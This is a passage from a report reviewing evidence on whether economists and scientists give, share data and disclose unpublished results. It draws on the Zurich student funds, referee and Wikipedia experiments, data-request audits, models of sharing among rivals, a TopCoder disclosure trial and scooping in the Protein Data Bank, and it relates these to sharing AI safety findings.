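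The clearest difference is therefore in the minority who gave nothing. Each economist accounts for 1.3 percentage points, so a few people can change that result considerably. It is also uncertain because more than half of the professors never sent a usable reply. Income is the main confounder for the 91% figure. If economists at that private university out-earned their colleagues by more than economists did elsewhere, the researchers overestimated what the economists in their survey could afford to give.

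### The Zurich student funds

Frey and Meier used a much larger set of records instead of asking people what they gave. The records covered 96,783 decisions about whether to donate, made by 28,586 University of Zurich students over five semesters between 1998 and 2001. Every semester, each student had to decide whether to add a small voluntary payment to the compulsory fees. Seven Swiss francs (about $4.20) went to a fund that gave cheap loans to needy students, and five francs (about $3) went to a fund for foreign students.

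| Stage of study | Economics and business students who gave to at least one fund | Other students who gave |
|---|---|---|
| First decision, before any lecture | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| Basic stage, about two years | 67.2% | 71.1% |
| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% |
| Doctoral | 61.3% | 60.6% |
| All decisions | 61.8% | 68.7% |

The gap was almost 5 points before the students had heard any lectures, compared with 7 points overall. That is good evidence of a selection effect. But the gap grew to 14 points in the main stage, which looks like a training effect.

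Frey and Meier argue that studying economics did not make students less generous, because the widening gap in giving came from business students. Students chose between economics proper and business after the basic stage. In the main stage, 66% of the economists gave, compared with 54% of the business students. Before they specialised, 73% of the future economists had given, about the same share as among other students, but only 61% of the future business students had, so the less generous students tended to choose business.

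Frey and Meier tested the effect of economics training directly by following the same students over time, which controls for fixed differences in character. Further semesters of economics had no significant effect on giving. The test could use only the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once, and its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Still, any effect of training should be strongest among doctoral students, and those in economics gave about as often as those in other subjects.

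The comparison group matters here too. Economics and business students gave more often than veterinary students (58%) and nearly as often as law students (63%), while arts students (72%) and theology students (77%) gave most often. Computer science students were near the middle at 66%. Frey and Meier also estimate that in law, medicine, veterinary medicine and computer science, doctoral students were less willing to give, relative to arts students, than students at an earlier stage. Courses in game theory cannot explain the decline in these subjects.

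Students' opinions of these particular funds are a confounder that cannot be controlled for with the main records. In an online survey with 2,321 usable replies, economics and business students were more critical of the funds and further to the political right. After Frey and Meier controlled for these views and for income, economics and business students in general were more likely to give than others, although business students in the main stage still gave less. Some of the students who ticked neither box may have thought the funds a poor use of money. Students who expected a larger share of their fellow students to give were also more likely to give themselves. This fits conditional cooperation, but people who give may also assume that others are like them.

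### Deadlines, cash and publicity for referees

Anyone can give money to a student loan fund, but only a specialist can judge whether a specialised paper is sound. Journals depend on referees to do this, and the referees bear most of the burden. A slow report also delays the author and future readers.

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, ran an experiment with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. They randomly assigned the referees to four groups. The control group had six weeks to submit a report. A second group had four weeks, and a third had four weeks and the promise of $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publicly post how long each referee took.

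All three treatments produced faster reports. The shorter deadline made a substantial difference at no cost to the journal, and the $100 sped up reports further. Publicity had a smaller effect overall but worked particularly well on tenured professors, who responded less than other referees to the deadline and the cash. A plausible reason is that $100 matters less to a well-paid professor, who may also have more of a reputation to protect.

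Chetty and colleagues found that after they stopped paying referees, those who had been paid were no slower than those who had only had the four-week deadline. They tested this because economists have long worried that payment might make people less willing to work unpaid. The quality of reports hardly changed when referees submitted them faster.

Random assignment removes the confounders present in the other field records, so the treatments almost certainly caused the differences. But they barely affected whether people agreed to review at all. The experiment is therefore evidence about how to speed up experts who have already accepted a task, and is much less useful to a journal that cannot find reviewers.

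### Asking economists to improve Wikipedia

Chen, Farzan and colleagues studied the earlier decision of whether to take the work on, using Wikipedia, which anyone can read. For the working paper *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (2020), they emailed 3,974 academic economists, each with at least five papers in a public research archive. They asked whether each economist would spend 10 to 20 minutes commenting on a few Wikipedia articles in their field.

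The researchers randomly varied two parts of the email. All the economists read that an average Wikipedia article gets 426 views a month, and about half also read that the articles they would receive got over 1,000. A third of the emails offered no private benefit. Another third mentioned that the articles might cite the economist's own work. The rest mentioned the possible citations and also promised a public acknowledgement on a page for Wikipedia's economics editors.

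Among economists who opened the plainest version of the request, 45% agreed to help. Mentioning the larger readership alone made no detectable difference. Among economists who also read about the larger readership, mentioning citations raised acceptance by about 6 percentage points, but this result is not significant at the usual threshold after correcting for the number of comparisons. Promising acknowledgement had no detectable further effect.

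Only 512 of the 1,603 economists who agreed went on to comment on at least one article, which is 13% of everyone invited. The published version, *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (2023), reports that none of the treatments had a significant effect on actual contributions.

The researchers also changed their explanation of why the citation message attracted people. The working paper treats a likely citation as a private benefit, while the published abstract treats the message as a signal that an article matches the economist's expertise. Both readings are reasonable, because telling an economist that an article may cite her work also tells her that it matches her expertise. Their analysis plan, *Motivating Contributions to Public Information Goods* (2018), is dated more than a year after they finished collecting data, so it protects less than usual against fitting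 the explanation to the results.

Economists wrote longer and better comments when the article was closer to their own research. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with comments about 18% longer. The researchers did not randomise this similarity, so enthusiasm for certain topics could explain part of the result. But it makes sense that specialists need less effort to correct a page on their own subject.

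Better-known economists were harder to recruit. In the regression estimates, an economist whose abstracts had ten times as many views was about 7 percentage points more likely to refuse. The working paper's text gives a rise of 25 points for one standard deviation, but its table cannot support that figure. Among economists who took part, those with more views wrote somewhat longer comments. The people with the most to contribute may be the hardest to recruit, probably because their time has more valuable uses.

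The experiment had no group of non-economists. Two of the researchers had earlier invited 9,532 psychologists to review Wikipedia articles, and 2% agreed. The studies differed in design, and the emails to economists named the recipient's specialty in the subject line, so the results don't show that economists are twenty times as public-spirited.

Chen and colleagues also describe Eureka, a system through which Xerox's service engineers shared tips for repairing machines. Many engineers downloaded tips, but only about 20% had ever submitted one that passed validation. The system still saved Xerox more than $100 million, so a shared collection can be valuable even when most of its users contribute nothing. Some of the other engineers may have had nothing new to add.

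### Comparison with the laboratory

Economists look less generous than others in the laboratory and in some of these records, but the difference is much smaller in the field. Marwell and Ames's economics graduate students gave about half as much as the high school students. At Zurich, the share of economics and business students who gave was about a tenth lower than among other students, and the economists in the survey of professors gave about a tenth less than their incomes predicted. These results are not strictly comparable, since the Zurich figure measures how many people gave and the other two measure how much money they gave, but the contrast between laboratory and field is large.

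One likely reason is that economists may treat a game as a test with a textbook answer, whereas a registration form with two boxes to tick has no such answer. Frey and Meier quote Robert Frank himself on the risk that economists treat games this way.

Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, replied to Frank and colleagues with a field test. Frank and colleagues had asked about a lost envelope only hypothetically, so Yezer and colleagues dropped real envelopes containing money in classrooms and counted how many came back. Economics classrooms returned more than others. Nobody knows who picked up the envelopes, so differences in age or sex could explain the result.

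The field records also cover both handing over money that belongs to somebody else, as with dues, fees and lost money, and giving money away, as with donations. Economists could be honest about their dues and still be somewhat less generous to charity. Releasing a safety finding is closer to a gift unless a contract or professional norm requires it, so the records of donations and Wikipedia comments are more relevant here.

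Differences in income can hide real differences in generosity between fields or create apparent ones. Economists' donations appear typical in dollars but slightly low relative to their income. In the comparison of dues, higher earners had more to gain from lying. Zurich students with more money gave more, and those who paid more of their own living costs gave less, so students in a field that attracts richer people could seem more generous than they are.

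Self-reports are also unreliable. In the Zurich survey, 73% of respondents said they gave to the funds, but the university's records show that 68% of all students did. Either some respondents lied or generous students were more willing to answer. The economists who agreed to help Wikipedia and never did are a more striking example. Economists may also be more candid than other professors about giving nothing, as their record on dues might suggest. If so, some of the gap in the charity survey is a difference in honesty, and other professors are less generous than they claim.

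## What scientists share: surveys and test requests

Data and unpublished results are much more like safety findings than association dues or charitable donations are, so requests for them are a closer test of whether scientists would share safety findings. Scientists can share them in two ways. Specific sharing means answering one colleague's request for data or materials, and general sharing means releasing results to everyone before publication, for example at a conference. A scientist may do one and not the other, because the drawbacks and rewards differ. The evidence comes mostly from biologists and psychologists at universities and public institutes, and none of it covers AI researchers separately.

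### Requests for a paper and for data

For *Sharing of science is most likely among male scientists* (2017), Massen, Bauer and colleagues emailed researchers who had recently published on comparative psychology or social cognition. The researchers did not know they were in an experiment. One sender first asked each of them for a PDF of a recent paper. A different sender then emailed some of those whose papers contained suitable data to ask whether they would in principle share data for a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). The senders were two master's students and two postdoctoral researchers, a man and a woman at each level. They offered nothing in return, not even co-authorship.

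Of 288 researchers asked for a paper, 77.8% sent it. Of the 106 asked about data, 58.5% (about 62) agreed to share it. Massen and colleagues counted silence as a refusal, but nobody refused outright to send a paper, and only ten people refused outright to share data. By these figures, 34 people never answered the data request, and roughly 86% of those who did answer agreed to share.

These rates are high for a favour to a stranger, but neither request took much effort. Sending a paper takes a minute and may earn a citation. Agreeing in principle to share data takes even less effort, and Massen and colleagues never asked for the data. The 58.5% therefore measures willingness, and some who said yes might not have sent their data.

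Men agreed more often than women, mainly because they were especially responsive to other men. They answered women at about the same rate as women answered anyone. The rate for requests from one man to another was about 15 percentage points higher than for all other combinations, and men favoured other men most clearly when the request was for data. Massen and colleagues suggest male networks in science as a possible explanation and, more speculatively, an evolutionary history of bonding among men. But two men and two women sent all the emails, so the apparent effect of the sender's sex could be due to those four people.

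Other evidence on sex differences is inconsistent. *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Academic Scientists* (Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues, 2009) cites one survey in which men refused more requests, one in which women refused more, and one that found no difference.

Men with a higher h-index, which combines how much a scientist has published with how often others cite that work, were less likely to help. Women showed no such pattern, though few women in the sample had a high h-index. Prominent men may have helped less because they are less generous or because they get more email.

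### When authors have promised to share

Many journals require authors to state how readers can get their data, and authors often say the data are available on reasonable request. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, tested whether researchers keep this promise. They requested data for 1,792 biomedical articles whose authors had said they would share. Only 14% replied, and about 7% sent the data.

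Part of the gap between 7% and 58.5% comes from the difference between agreeing to share data and sending it. About half of the authors who replied to Gabelica and colleagues sent data, while 86% of those who replied to Massen and colleagues said they were willing to. Before sending data, researchers may need to clean and explain it, and with medical data they may also need to check that nobody can identify the patients.

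But most of the gap comes from how many researchers replied. About two-thirds answered the question about data in the psychology experiment, nearly five times the rate in the biomedical audit. Massen and colleagues wrote as researchers in the same field with a plausible project in mind, which probably made their emails harder to ignore than a request from people auditing hundreds of journals. Some of the biomedical authors may never have seen the message, and others may have found it easier to say nothing than to openly break a promise.

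Campbell, Clarridge and colleagues asked American geneticists about making and refusing such requests in *Data withholding in academic genetics* (2002). Among those who had asked other academics for data, materials or information about published work, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Only 12% of geneticists said that they had refused anyone. Both figures could be accurate, because someone who makes many requests needs only one refusal to count among the 47%, and a few people with sought-after materials may account for many of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues found that about one request in ten ended in refusal. But people have a reason to forget or play down their own refusals, so the 12% is probably too low.

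The most common reason for withholding was the effort of producing the material, which 80% of those who had withheld something mentioned. Many also wanted to protect their own chance to publish, or that of a student or junior colleague. Among geneticists, 28% said they had been unable to confirm published research because someone denied them access to data.

### Helping a rival who asks

In *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Competing Academic Researchers*, the final version of their paper, Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues model the choices behind both kinds of sharing as two games. They assume that scientists are competing to solve one problem and that whoever solves it completely wins a prize worth W. The prize can be a publication, a Nobel Prize or income from a product.

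In the game for specific sharing, suppose Ben asks his rival Anna for a cell line. If she sends it, she incurs a cost c to prepare it, and her chance of winning falls by δ while Ben's rises by the same amount. She gets nothing immediately in return. But with probability α, the two will compete again on a later problem, and Ben will have something Anna needs.

If Anna refused him, Ben will refuse her. If she helped, he has to decide whether to return the favour. Refusing would damage his reputation by an amount R, because their colleagues expect people to repay favours. Ben therefore helps only if

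R > δW + c,

which means that the damage to his reputation is greater than what he gives up by helping. Anna can work this out in advance. If the condition fails, she refuses at the start. If it holds, and assuming for simplicity that δ and c are the same for both of them, she helps when

α > (δW + c) / (2δW + V + c),

where V is the value of Ben's material to her apart from its effect on the current contest.

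Suppose the prize is worth 100, sharing shifts the odds of winning it by 10 percentage points, preparing the material costs 2, and Ben's material would be worth 20 to Anna. Ben returns the favour if refusing would damage his reputation by more than 12. Anna then helps if she sees more than a 29% chance of needing him later. A bigger prize makes both of them less willing to help. If it doubles to 200, Ben returns the favour only if refusing would damage his reputation by more than 22, and Anna helps only if she sees more than a 35% chance of needing him later.

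The formula somewhat overstates the case for sharing because it includes Anna's loss only when the later exchange never happens. If she bears the loss either way, the chance of that exchange must exceed 40% with the smaller prize and 55% with the larger one. The conclusion about prizes stays the same.

Anna never helps if α is zero, for instance because she is about to retire or Ben is about to leave research. She also never helps if the community has no norm of returning favours, because Ben would take the cell line and give nothing back. The 2009 version of the paper instead treated sharing as a prisoner's dilemma that two scientists play repeatedly without knowing when it will end. In that game, the fear of losing access to each other's materials can keep both scientists sharing without any wider norm, as long as they expect to keep dealing with each other. Evenly matched rivals are also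 the most likely to share, since a scientist who is clearly ahead has more to lose.

### Presenting unfinished work

In the game for general sharing, Anna has solved part of the problem and is deciding whether to present it at a conference. The audience may include someone who has solved a different part, who can give her useful feedback but can also combine her part with their own and finish first. If someone else finishes first, Anna deserves credit equal to the share of the problem she solved, which Haeussler and colleagues call σ. Whether she gets it depends on the winner's honesty and on whether anyone is checking.

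A winner who acknowledges Anna keeps (1 − σ)W. A winner who does not acknowledge her keeps the whole of W if nobody notices. But if a third researcher recognises Anna's idea, which happens with probability v, the winner gets no credit and suffers damage R to their reputation. Acknowledging her is the better choice when

v > σW / (R + W).

If the prize and the winner's reputation are each worth 100 and Anna has solved 40% of the problem, the winner acknowledges her only if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. Suppose each other researcher in the field has a 5% chance of recognising her idea. The field then needs at least seven people, including Anna and the winner, for the winner to acknowledge her.

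With only two researchers, nobody else can catch the winner taking Anna's credit, so she will never get credit for work that her rival finishes. She presents only if the feedback is worth more to her than the resulting drop in her chance of winning. If the prize is 100 and her chance falls by 10 percentage points, the feedback has to be worth more than 10. A bigger prize again discourages sharing, because it increases what Anna stands to lose and can tempt the winner to take her credit.

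This argument depends on other people being able to see what the winner did. It is very hard to catch a company that builds a rival's unpublished method into a product and publishes nothing about it, so under the model a scientist has little reason to expect credit from such a company.

Haeussler and colleagues acknowledge that their games leave out an important part of the case for openness. In the games, sharing changes who is likely to solve the problem but not how likely it is to be solved. The games explain why scientists withhold results, but they cannot be used to measure how much science loses when results are withheld.

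### The survey of German and British bioscientists

Haeussler and colleagues tested the two games with their 2007 survey of 1,173 bioscientists at universities and public research organisations, about a fifth of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in Germany. The scientists rated their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale. The two statements on general sharing were that they presented unpublished results at conferences and that they often withheld crucial parts when discussing such results. The two on specific sharing were that they discussed unpublished results only with people who would not pass them on, and that they first considered what useful information the other person might give them in future.

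| | Specific sharing | General sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Tougher competition in the field | Less | Less |
| Patents matter more for reputation | Less | Less, with a stronger link |
| Scientist has more patent applications | No clear link | Less |
| Field gives high esteem to whoever is first | No clear link | No clear link |
| Scientist believes that openness is common in the field | More | More, with a stronger link |
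| Scientist is a professor | More | No clear link |
| Larger research team | More | Less |
| More basic research | More | More |

Competition discourages both kinds of sharing, as the games predict, but not by much. In the 2009 version, which used six statements instead of four, a one-point rise in competition on the five-point scale lowered the odds of a more willing answer by about 11% for both kinds. In the final paper, the simple correlations between competition and the four answers range from 0.05 to 0.08, so competition alone accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the answers.

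Haeussler and colleagues warn that prizes and rankings may reduce sharing. Their survey supports this only indirectly, because they used competition as a measure of the stakes and didn't ask about particular prizes. The closest question was whether a scientist's peers highly esteem the first person to find a result, and the answers had no clear link with either kind of sharing. Scientists who said that publications mattered more for their reputation were, if anything, slightly more willing to share generally. Presenting work early may help them claim credit, which would offset the fear that someone else will publish first.

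The evidence on patents is stronger. Where patents mattered for reputation, scientists were less willing to share, both generally and one-to-one. The link was stronger for general sharing, probably because a public presentation can destroy the right to a patent, while a private conversation need not. On VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, the same team wrote in 2009 that patents reduce general sharing but not one-to-one sharing. That is true of the number of patents a scientist has applied for, but both versions of the paper found less sharing of both kinds where patents mattered more to a scientist's reputation.

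Professors, who in Germany had tenure while most lower ranks did not, were more willing to engage in specific sharing. This fits the first game, because tenured scientists can expect to still be around when a favour is returned. Members of large teams may find requests easier to handle and need less outside feedback. But when Haeussler and colleagues excluded scientists with more than 99 people in their team or reporting to them, the link between team size and specific sharing disappeared, while the link with general sharing remained.

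Scientists who thought that others in their field exchanged information openly were more open themselves. This looks like conditional cooperation, although scientists who share a lot may also get more in return and conclude that their field is open. Scientists who believed that people lose their reputation for exploiting others' ideas were not clearly more or less open, even though the second game depends on such penalties.

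The two statements about specific sharing are also an imperfect test of the first game. Neither mentions a request for data or materials. Haeussler and colleagues counted scientists as less willing to share if they consider what a colleague could offer later, but Anna decides this way too, even when she decides to help. Their scores may therefore measure how freely scientists share without expecting anything back, more than how often they would agree to a request.

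### Differences between fields

Bioscience is unusually competitive and has close links to industry, so its scientists may be more secretive than those in other fields. But among life scientists, Campbell and colleagues found that geneticists were about as likely as the rest to refuse a request, even though much of the concern about secrecy had been about genetics.

Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues (2018), in *Prepublication disclosure of scientific results*, compared general sharing much more broadly, surveying 7,103 university researchers in nine fields. In seven of the nine, more than half of the researchers disclosed results before publication. Fields also differed in how often researchers disclosed results early and in whether they held back crucial results when presenting in public. About 70% of the variation in disclosure between fields was related to what researchers believed about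 norms, competition and commercial use. As in the bioscience survey, these are researchers' own reports about their fields, and openness could shape those beliefs as well as result from them.

Researchers said they disclosed early to get feedback and credit and to attract collaborators. Some also wanted to deter others from working on exactly the same problem. Haeussler and colleagues left deterrence out of their second game, where presenting can only help rivals. If an early announcement leads a rival to work on something else, a scientist in a race may gain by sharing.

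### Fear of exploitation

Two scientists with the same incentives may respond differently to the same request. In *Among Us*, Altenmüller, Fligge and Gollwitzer (2023) tested whether a trait called victim sensitivity predicts knowledge hiding. Victim sensitivity is a lasting fear of being taken advantage of, and knowledge hiding means deliberately withholding something that another person has asked for.

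In the first study, 93 researchers in Germany filled in a questionnaire on victim sensitivity and then recalled a time when they had trusted someone who might have exploited that trust. They later rated how suspicious they were of other people and how they would respond if a colleague asked for expertise or data, including by pretending not to have it. More fearful researchers were more inclined to hide knowledge (a correlation of 0.33), and suspicion appeared to explain part of the link.

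Altenmüller and colleagues also tested whether reminding people that they belong to the research community would help, as reminders of a shared identity often do in other groups. Half of the participants wrote about what they could do as individuals about wasted paper and fake news, and the other half wrote about what scientists like them could do. The reminder seemed to backfire, as suspicion predicted knowledge hiding only among people who had written about scientists. In a second study, with 97 researchers, those who had written about scientists described themselves as less warm, though no less competent. Altenmüller and colleagues suggested that the reminder had made people think of researchers as competitors.

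A third study cast doubt on this explanation. It had 272 participants from Europe, North America and Australia, and Altenmüller and colleagues had registered their plan in advance. Fear of exploitation again predicted knowledge hiding, though more weakly (a correlation of 0.18), and suspicion predicted it more strongly (0.44). But the reminder made no significant difference to the link between suspicion and hiding, or to how researchers described themselves. Together, the studies show at most that the reminder did not help and may have done harm in one small German sample.

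Participants in both studies said they would rarely hide knowledge, scoring about 1.5 or 1.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, even though they had all just been thinking about misplaced trust. Fear of exploitation was not significantly related to researchers' views on open science practices such as publishing data. This suggests that the fear matters more when a particular person asks for something, which would be another difference between specific and general sharing. However, the studies measured fear, suspicion and hiding in a single questionnaire, so they cannot show that fear causes hiding. A general distrust of people might produce both.

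### Competition and plans to publish openly

Thomas, Bourg and Saxe (2025), in *Beliefs about social dynamics and open science*, predicted that researchers who saw their field as competitive and hierarchical would be less supportive of open science. They asked scientists at a US research university whether they planned to share the manuscript, data, code and research instruments from their next publication, and how important this sharing was. They also asked whether success in the field was a zero-sum game, whether researchers had to guard against the theft of ideas, and how much influence prestigious people had.

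Perceived competition and hierarchy did not predict attitudes or plans about open science in a survey of 271 volunteers or in a second survey of 299 people at laboratory meetings. In the second survey, researchers who said they shared in order to cooperate with others were more supportive of open science, but the two questions measure nearly the same thing, which is whether people like sharing.

The null result may reflect how little the researchers differed. In the volunteer survey, average support was above 4 on a five-point scale and the median was 5, so there was little variation for competition to explain. Haeussler and colleagues found only a weak effect of competition, and Thomas and colleagues, with about a quarter as many people in each survey, could also easily have missed an effect of that size.

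The two surveys also covered different stages of a project. The bioscientists answered questions about unpublished results, which a rival could still use to finish first. Thomas and colleagues asked what people would release with their next publication, when their claim to the main result is secure. Competition may therefore delay sharing more than it prevents it. A delay can still matter in safety research, because a finding about a dangerous flaw is most useful while the affected system is in use.

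In both of Thomas and colleagues' surveys, researchers said that they shared to help the public and to cooperate, but that others shared because of requirements or for prestige. Gerlach's economics students were similarly pessimistic about others, expecting low offers from them. If researchers underestimate how much their colleagues want to cooperate, and if they are conditional cooperators, telling them what their colleagues really think might increase sharing. Thomas and colleagues suggest testing this.

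### Who answers these surveys

People who volunteer for a survey about sharing may be more generous than those who ignore it. In Haeussler and colleagues' bioscience survey, 13% of the invited publishing researchers and 20% of the invited inventors took part. The team found no difference in willingness to share between early and late respondents, which is mildly reassuring, but the comparison doesn't include people who never answered. For their third study, Altenmüller and colleagues contacted 9,895 researchers and received 300 completed questionnaires, a response rate of about 3%. They acknowledge that the suspicious researchers they most wanted to study may have been the least likely to reply.

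Thomas and colleagues tested for this bias by recruiting in two ways at the same university. They emailed 1,000 people, of whom 27% completed the survey. They also visited 26 laboratory meetings, where most people did not know the purpose of the visit beforehand and 95% of those present took part. Support for open science was very high in both groups, although the researchers had expected it to be much higher among those who volunteered by email.

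Volunteer bias therefore doesn't seem to have inflated support much at that university. It may still have affected which laboratories took part, because the researchers contacted 35 laboratory heads but visited only 26 groups. The visits also concerned the dean's plans for supporting open science, which may have encouraged favourable answers. Because nearly everyone at the university supports openness, it is also a poor place to study how sceptics differ from enthusiasts.

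The test requests avoid most of this problem, because Massen and colleagues counted everyone who ignored their emails and asked for consent only afterwards. Only four people withdrew their responses to each request. But their data request, like the surveys, measured willingness to share. Gabelica and colleagues requested the actual data from researchers who had all promised in print to share it, and more than nine in ten did not send any. Given a gap that large, stated support for openness, however sincere, is a poor guide to how many scientists will do the work of sharing when asked.

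## Experiments and natural comparisons that change the rewards

Surveys are weak evidence of whether different rewards would make scientists share more, because scientists who face different rewards usually differ in other ways. A biologist in a field with many patents may have different training, colleagues and ambitions from one in a field with few. Better evidence comes from studies in which similar people face different rewards, either because an experimenter set the rewards or because two teams were pursuing the same result and one finished first.

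The people in these studies are undergraduates, programmers in an online contest, structural biologists (who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules) and members of the public playing the part of technology companies.

### Sharing when secrecy pays

Developers of open source software give away code that they could sometimes sell. Earlier research mostly covered established communities, where contributors get help and recognition in return. Gächter, von Krogh and Haefliger (2010), in *Initiating private-collective innovation*, asked why anyone shares before such a community exists. They used a laboratory game because this is hard to study in the field, where people who keep an idea to themselves leave no record of it.

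A leader decides whether to share her knowledge or conceal it. A follower sees her choice and then decides whether to share his own. Each player starts with 10 points and gains 20 if the other shares. Sharing does not directly reduce a player's points, but a player who shares gives up the chance of an extra "exclusivity payoff". A player who receives knowledge without giving any back may earn this payoff, because nobody else can sell a product that combines what both players know.

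| | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 30 | 30 |
| Only the leader shares | 10 | 30 + follower's exclusivity payoff |
| Only the follower shares | 30 + leader's exclusivity payoff | 10 |
| Neither shares | 10 | 10 |

Gächter and colleagues set each player's exclusivity payoff at 0, 10, 20 or 30 points, which makes 16 combinations. Their 228 undergraduates at two Swiss universities played all 16 and learned other people's choices only at the end. Followers stated what they would do if the leader shared and if she concealed. The instructions called the options "left" and "right" and never mentioned knowledge, so the players had little reason to think about norms of science or software.

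When the follower's exclusivity payoff is zero, a purely selfish follower earns the same whether he shares or not. With any higher payoff, he conceals after the leader has shared. The students were less selfish than that, but the exclusivity payoff still had a very large effect. The leader's exclusivity payoff was zero in the four versions below.

| Follower's exclusivity payoff | Leaders who shared | Followers who shared in return | Chance that a random pair both share |
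|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 73% | 62% |
| 10 | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| 20 | 46% | 18% | 8% |
| 30 | 42% | 13% | 6% |

Offering the follower an extra 10 points, worth 0.40 Swiss francs, for concealing after the leader had shared cut mutual sharing by 46 percentage points. Offering the leader the same amount for concealing cut it by only 20 percentage points. This is probably because the follower is certain to get the extra payoff once the leader has shared, while the leader gets it only if the follower shares anyway.

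Leaders seem to have anticipated some of this. Given how followers behaved, a leader could expect an average of about 25 points from sharing and 19 from concealing when neither player had an exclusivity payoff. When the follower stood to gain an extra 10 points, the leader could expect about 16 points from sharing and 19 from concealing. More than half of leaders still shared in that case, although on average they earned less than they would have by concealing.

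Gächter and colleagues attribute part of the sharing to a dislike of unequal outcomes. In the model they use, a follower gives up his exclusivity payoff *a* if each point he earns above the leader bothers him as much as losing more than *a*/(20 + *a*) of a point. That threshold is a third of a point when the payoff is 10 and three-fifths when it is 30. They used estimates of how much students typically mind being ahead to predict that about 40% of followers would share whenever they could gain by concealing. At most 29% did, and only 13% at the highest payoff, so these students were less fair-minded than predicted, or at least less willing to give up points for fairness.

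On average, 45% of followers also shared with leaders who had concealed, which benefited the leader and left the follower earning less than the leader. Gächter and colleagues suggest that these followers wanted to increase total earnings. But the choice did not affect a follower's own earnings, and 45% is close to the 50% expected if followers chose at random.

The results suggest that a sharing rule should first reduce what recipients can gain by keeping things to themselves. Some open source licences do this. Under the GNU General Public License, anyone who distributes software built on the licensed code must release that software on the same terms, which removes the gain from exclusivity. An evaluation tool could carry such a licence, but the licence would help much less with a safety finding, because copyright protects the text of a program or paper and not the idea in it.

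The game also leaves out the effort of sharing, the geneticists' most common reason for withholding. If sharing took any effort, selfish players in the game would always conceal. The researchers assume it takes none because sending code over the internet is almost effortless, but that assumption is unrealistic for an evaluation tool that needs documentation.

### Disclosure during a contest or at its end

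When researchers share their results matters, as well as whether they share them. Scientists usually release results when a paper is finished, but in the Human Genome Project, more than a thousand scientists in at least 19 countries agreed to make their sequence data public within 24 hours of discovery, in return for stable funding. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) use this example in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* to introduce an experiment on how early release affects a research effort.

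They expected early disclosure to let other people build on unfinished work sooner. But they also expected it to give researchers less reason to take part and work hard, because it is difficult to give proper credit for a fragment of code or a half-finished method, while others know how to cite a published paper. Researchers would also tend to converge on whichever approach looked successful first and explore fewer alternatives.

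The experiment took place on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve software problems. Entrants had two weeks to write an algorithm for a genomics problem from Harvard Medical School. The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries. About 44% were professionals and the rest were students, so they resemble the engineers at an AI company more than the players in any of the laboratory games do.

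Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the participants by skill, divided the ranking into consecutive sets of three, and randomly assigned one member of each set to each of three groups. In the first group, participants could inspect and reuse each other's solutions as soon as they were submitted. In the second, solutions stayed private until the contest ended. In the third, solutions were private in the first week and open in the second. Prizes depended on a participant's rank within their own group. According to Joho the Blog's notes on a talk by Lakhani, *Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation* (2014), a computer scored the submissions and there were prizes at the end of each week.

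The main comparison is between the first two groups. Several of the results below come from *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, the Innovation Growth Lab's summary in a database of innovation trials, and from the Lab's fuller record of the trial.

| | Disclosure during the contest | Disclosure at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and effort | Lower | Higher |
| Reuse | Many participants studied others' submissions | Not possible during the contest |
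| Approaches tried | Fewer | More |
| Performance over time | Rose smoothly and clustered near the maximum | Less stable |
| Quality of solutions | Higher | Lower, with much effort spent on weaker approaches |

Both predicted drawbacks appeared, but the group with early disclosure still produced better solutions with less work. Its members could drop a poor approach as soon as somebody posted a better one, while people in the other group kept refining methods that were never going to win. A drop in effort after a rule requires openness therefore does not prove that the rule has failed.

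Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalising from the better solutions, and regard the trade-offs as the more general finding. The best time to disclose should depend on the problem. The Innovation Growth Lab suggests that early disclosure is more useful when an effective solution already exists, and that disclosure at the end may work better when none does, because it encourages people to test a wider range of ideas. By that reasoning, improvements to an existing test for dangerous model behaviour are good candidates for early sharing. It is less clear that researchers should converge early on one approach to a safety problem that nobody knows how to solve.

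Boudreau and Lakhani acknowledge one serious statistical weakness in the experiment. They assigned 733 people at random, but people within a group influenced one another, so the experiment amounts to one trial of each rule. A single brilliant early submission could have improved everyone's results in the open group. The third group's results agreed with the main comparison, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

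Disclosure was also compulsory. Participants in the open group could keep an idea private only by not submitting it, so the experiment measured how people respond to a rule, not whether they would share by choice. These conditions resemble those at an AI company that requires employees to post unfinished safety work internally, but not those facing a researcher at a company with no such rule.

### What a lost race costs

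Fear of getting scooped is one of the main reasons scientists give for secrecy, but it is hard to measure what a scooped team loses. Teams that publish second may also be weaker, or may have worked on something slightly different. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found a field where one can observe both the winning and the scooped teams.

Structural biologists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a worldwide archive of molecular structures that began in 1971. Journals generally require the deposit before publishing a paper, and the archive usually keeps the structure confidential until the paper appears. Its records therefore include the dates when each team submitted its structure and when the structure became public.

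Researchers can use these dates to identify races. Suppose one team deposits a protein structure in March, another deposits the same structure in April, and neither deposit becomes public until June. The second team could not have copied the first team's deposit, so both must have been working on the protein at the same time. The team whose structure becomes public first wins the race, and the other is scooped. Most fields have no comparable record, because a team that loses a race may quietly change its topic and leave no record of its work.

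Scooped teams were less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations. In an earlier version of the paper, Hill and Stein (2023) report that scooped teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. The priority rule gives the winner an advantage, but far from all the credit. If the winning paper gets 100 citations, the losing one gets about 79, or roughly 44% of the total.

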